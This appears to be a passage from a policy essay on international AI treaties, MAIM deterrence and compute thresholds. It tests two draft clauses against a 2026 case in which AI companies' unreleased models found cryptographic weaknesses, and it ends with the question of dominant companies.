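AI makes it even harder to measure a state's power. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. Two governments can examine the same model and disagree about who is ahead. One may enter a crisis without knowing that the other has already broken into its networks.

Chips are easier to count, but they are only an input. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, after four years a run at the 10²⁴ limit would achieve as much as a run of about 8 × 10²⁵ today. The draft deals with this by letting a technical body change the limits and by banning research into better methods. Its drafters concede that the ban is hard to verify, since a new approach might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

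The draft also shows how hard it is to find a judge whom the strongest states would accept. A party may take protective action before anyone has ruled on its evidence, and an Executive Council then reviews whether the action was necessary and proportionate. The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts by consensus. Either could apparently block a finding against itself if it bombed a data centre in a third country, and either could certainly block an inspection of its own sites.

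For a smaller state this is not much better than MAIM, where the frightened power decides alone. Scher and colleagues could answer that neither great power would sign anything else, and that the procedure still helps because a government waiting for an answer has one reason not to attack yet. A party must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and clarify matters within five days. Once the Council approves an inspection, the host has 24 hours to open the site. A state that attacks must publish its reasons as soon as security permits and say what would make it stop.

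Parties to the draft also promise not to retaliate against protective actions that meet its conditions. In bargaining models of war, a norm that reduces an attacker's losses means that smaller shifts in power can lead to war, so this promise could bring attacks forward. Supporters of MAIM hope instead that the fear of sabotage will stop dangerous projects from starting. Rehman and colleagues doubt this, arguing in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged.

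A calculation shows when the doubt is justified. Suppose a state spends 2 on a project that would be worth 10 if it succeeded. If the chance of sabotage is 70 per cent, the state can expect to gain 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1, so it goes ahead. If sabotage would only destroy the project, the chance must be above 80 per cent to deter the state. If the attack would also inflict a further loss of 5, a chance of about 53 per cent is enough. Reliable deterrence may therefore require punishment as well as sabotage, and a nuclear power is more likely to retaliate for a punishment than for the unexplained failure of a training run.

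Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can be useful even when they do not stop a project. A state that fears sabotage may choose safer research methods, or spend money on protection instead of speed. This is plausible, but the protection makes the project harder to inspect and sabotage, which weakens the arrangement they want to preserve.

Those who draft a norm may also exempt their own advantages from it. The institute's draft lets states keep their existing models but limits further training of them. A country without any models could not lawfully train its own to the level of those already held elsewhere, except by finding more efficient methods, and the treaty restricts that research too. At Utrecht, Louis XIV gave up special trading terms with Spain, while Britain acquired its own contract with the Spanish. Unequal terms need not ruin a treaty, though. The Non-Proliferation Treaty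 lets five states keep nuclear weapons and denies them to its other members. It has 191 parties, although India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left.

Finally, the possible harm is so large that almost any probability can seem to justify an attack. Scher and colleagues call even a 10 per cent risk of extinction unacceptable. Patell and Guest expect that some governments might accept a risk of nuclear war to escape a threat to their existence. Like Vattel's formula, this reasoning leaves out the harm the attack itself may do. Suppose officials think a rival has a 2 per cent chance of subjugating their country, and that bombing the rival's data centres would cut this to 1 per cent but carry a 3 per cent risk of nuclear war. If the two disasters are equally bad, the bombing makes the country less safe.

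Scher and colleagues compare the creation of a superintelligence by a non-signatory to a mass thermonuclear exchange. If the two are comparable, a strike is worth its risk only if it reduces the danger from AI by more than it increases the danger of nuclear war. A norm could require governments to publish estimates of both effects. The estimates would be rough, but having to publish them would make it harder for ministers to ignore the added risk of nuclear war.

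### Two draft clauses

A bright-line clause against AI dominance might read as follows:

> No party shall carry out, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to carry out, a training run of more than 10²⁷ operations unless it has told the other parties thirty days beforehand and admitted their inspectors. If a party breaks this rule, the others may refuse to sell it AI chips and chipmaking equipment until inspectors confirm that the run has stopped. This article gives no right to use force.

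The number is illustrative. It is a thousand times higher than the institute's limit because the clause is meant to reveal very large projects, not to end them.

A standard might read:

> No party shall use AI to gain a position from which it could impose its will on the others without effective resistance. A party with serious reason to believe that another is gaining such a position may ask for assurances. If it does not receive adequate ones, it may take the measures necessary to protect itself.

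Diplomats would probably find the standard easier to agree on, since each could interpret it as covering the danger that worried his own government. Hendrycks and Khoja defend this kind of vagueness, pointing out that domestic law relies on words like "reasonable", and that nobody has taken down the American power grid even though the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response.

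The first comparison leaves out the courts. A driver who must take reasonable care can look up how judges have applied the phrase, and a judge decides any dispute between him and another driver. The second comparison is closer, but it concerns an act that everyone would recognise as an attack, whereas the standard above applies to a state doing research on its own territory.

### The clauses applied to the cryptographic weaknesses

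On 5 December 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they say their researchers found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

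The government had issued two notices three days earlier, which are compared in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). In one, the National Security Agency, which both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. In the other, issued with two other federal bodies, it found no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how officials and the companies then coordinated their statements to calm the markets.

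Suppose both clauses had been in force and the United States and China were parties. Under the bright-line rule, China could ask only whether either company had trained its unreleased model with more than 10²⁷ operations and without notice. Inspectors could answer that from records of chips and electricity. If the United States had given notice, China could pursue the matter no further under the rule, even though American officials now knew of flaws in other countries' codes that those countries did not know about. The rule does not cover the discovery because its drafters thought about the size of models and not about codes, much as the Grand Alliance's article on France and Spain did not cover a union of Spain with Austria.

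The parties could add a second rule, that anyone who learns of a serious flaw in widely used cryptography must tell all the others which algorithm it affects within, say, ninety days. This would be easy to understand, but once thirty governments know where to look, some of them will find the flaw and use it against banks and hospitals that have not yet changed their systems. A longer deadline would give more banks and hospitals time to change, but it would also give the first state to know of the flaw longer to read other people's messages.

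The standard would give China's lawyers much more to argue. Only two American firms and their government know where the cryptography fails, and the agency that advises on the repair also has a use for the flaw. Because the companies withheld the dates of discovery, no foreign government can tell how long Washington knew before it warned anyone. New codes will not protect messages that were intercepted and stored before the change. The discoveries also came from models that the public has never seen, so there may be more discoveries.

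The American lawyers would first argue that a government that wanted to exploit the flaw for as long as possible would have kept quiet, but theirs told the whole world to change its codes and named public standards that China may also use. They could add that states have broken one another's codes for centuries without becoming dominant, so reading a rival's messages is not the same as imposing one's will on it.

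The American lawyers have the better case, though the warning is weaker evidence for it than they would like. The companies note in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. If Washington expected others to find the same flaws, it had to warn its own banks and agencies, and it could hardly do that in secret. It might therefore have issued the warning even if it cared only about its own interests.

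The clause does not specify which assurances would be adequate. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a complete attack is easy to verify, because anyone given the code can check that it recovers keys. A subtler improvement is harder to check, and even a machine-checked proof needs an expert to confirm that it proves the right statement. So the Americans could show what they had found if they were willing to share it. They might even prove part of it without sharing the method, by breaking test keys that Chinese cryptographers had made. But China would want to know that nobody had used the flaw against it, which no cryptographic test can show.

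If China demanded the methods themselves, the United States would almost certainly refuse, as even a harmless government would. Under the standard, China could then take whatever measures it thought necessary without having shown that anyone intended it harm. It might begin by breaking into the two companies' networks.

Secrecy is also a poor sign of bad intentions because the more dangerous a discovery is, the better the reasons for keeping it quiet. In July 2026 Anthropic had described two other discoveries in detail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that one weakened a proposed signature scheme and the other improved an attack on a reduced version of a common cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so the company could be open about them. A norm that treated silence as suspicious would therefore lead to most of its false accusations over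 the gravest discoveries.

Since 2021 China has required firms to report newly found flaws in their products to its industry ministry within two days, and American officials have worried that Chinese intelligence sees the reports first. If two Chinese companies had found these weaknesses, told Beijing and withheld the details, many people in Washington would have made the argument attributed above to China's lawyers. The bright-line rule would give the same answer for both countries.

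Neither existing proposal fits the case well. Under the institute's draft, the companies' models would probably have been illegal long before they found anything, because their training would have exceeded the limit. MAIM's clearest trigger is AI research that runs without people, and here human researchers were testing models. But under MAIM, states would also disrupt any project they see as an imminent threat to their survival, and they would decide for themselves whether a flaw in their codes is a sign of such a threat.

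### Companies

Both draft clauses bind states, although companies did the work in the cryptography case. The bright-line rule reaches companies indirectly, by requiring each government to prevent forbidden training under its jurisdiction. Scher and colleagues consider a company in one country that employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Under their draft, each of the three governments must stop the part on its territory, which leaves fewer gaps than a rule based only on where the company is registered.

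Foreign governments may not distinguish between a company and its state in any case. According to research cited by Patell and Guest, Chinese military analysts saw the abilities Google DeepMind showed with AlphaGo, its program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as an extension of American power. They would find more support for that view today. The American defence department has given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and in December two of these companies let officials help decide what to tell the world about a flaw in the world's codes.

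Most people would also want a company to report a dangerous discovery to its own government. A norm that counted such reports as evidence of a national bid for dominance would give companies a reason to tell nobody, or to publish immediately. A better clause would allow the report and regulate what the government did next, for example by setting a deadline for telling other states.

A company might also become dominant in its own right. The standard would not cover this, since it applies only to states that are party to the treaty. A foreign state that attacked the company's data centres would be attacking the country they stood in, so the home government would have to act, and it may be slow. Parliament passed its first major act to regulate the East India Company in 1773, sixteen years after the company's army had won control of Bengal. A treaty could at least require every party to have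 a law that lets it halt a training run and take charge of the chips. Other governments could check whether the law existed, but not whether ministers would use it against a company that paid a large share of the country's taxes.
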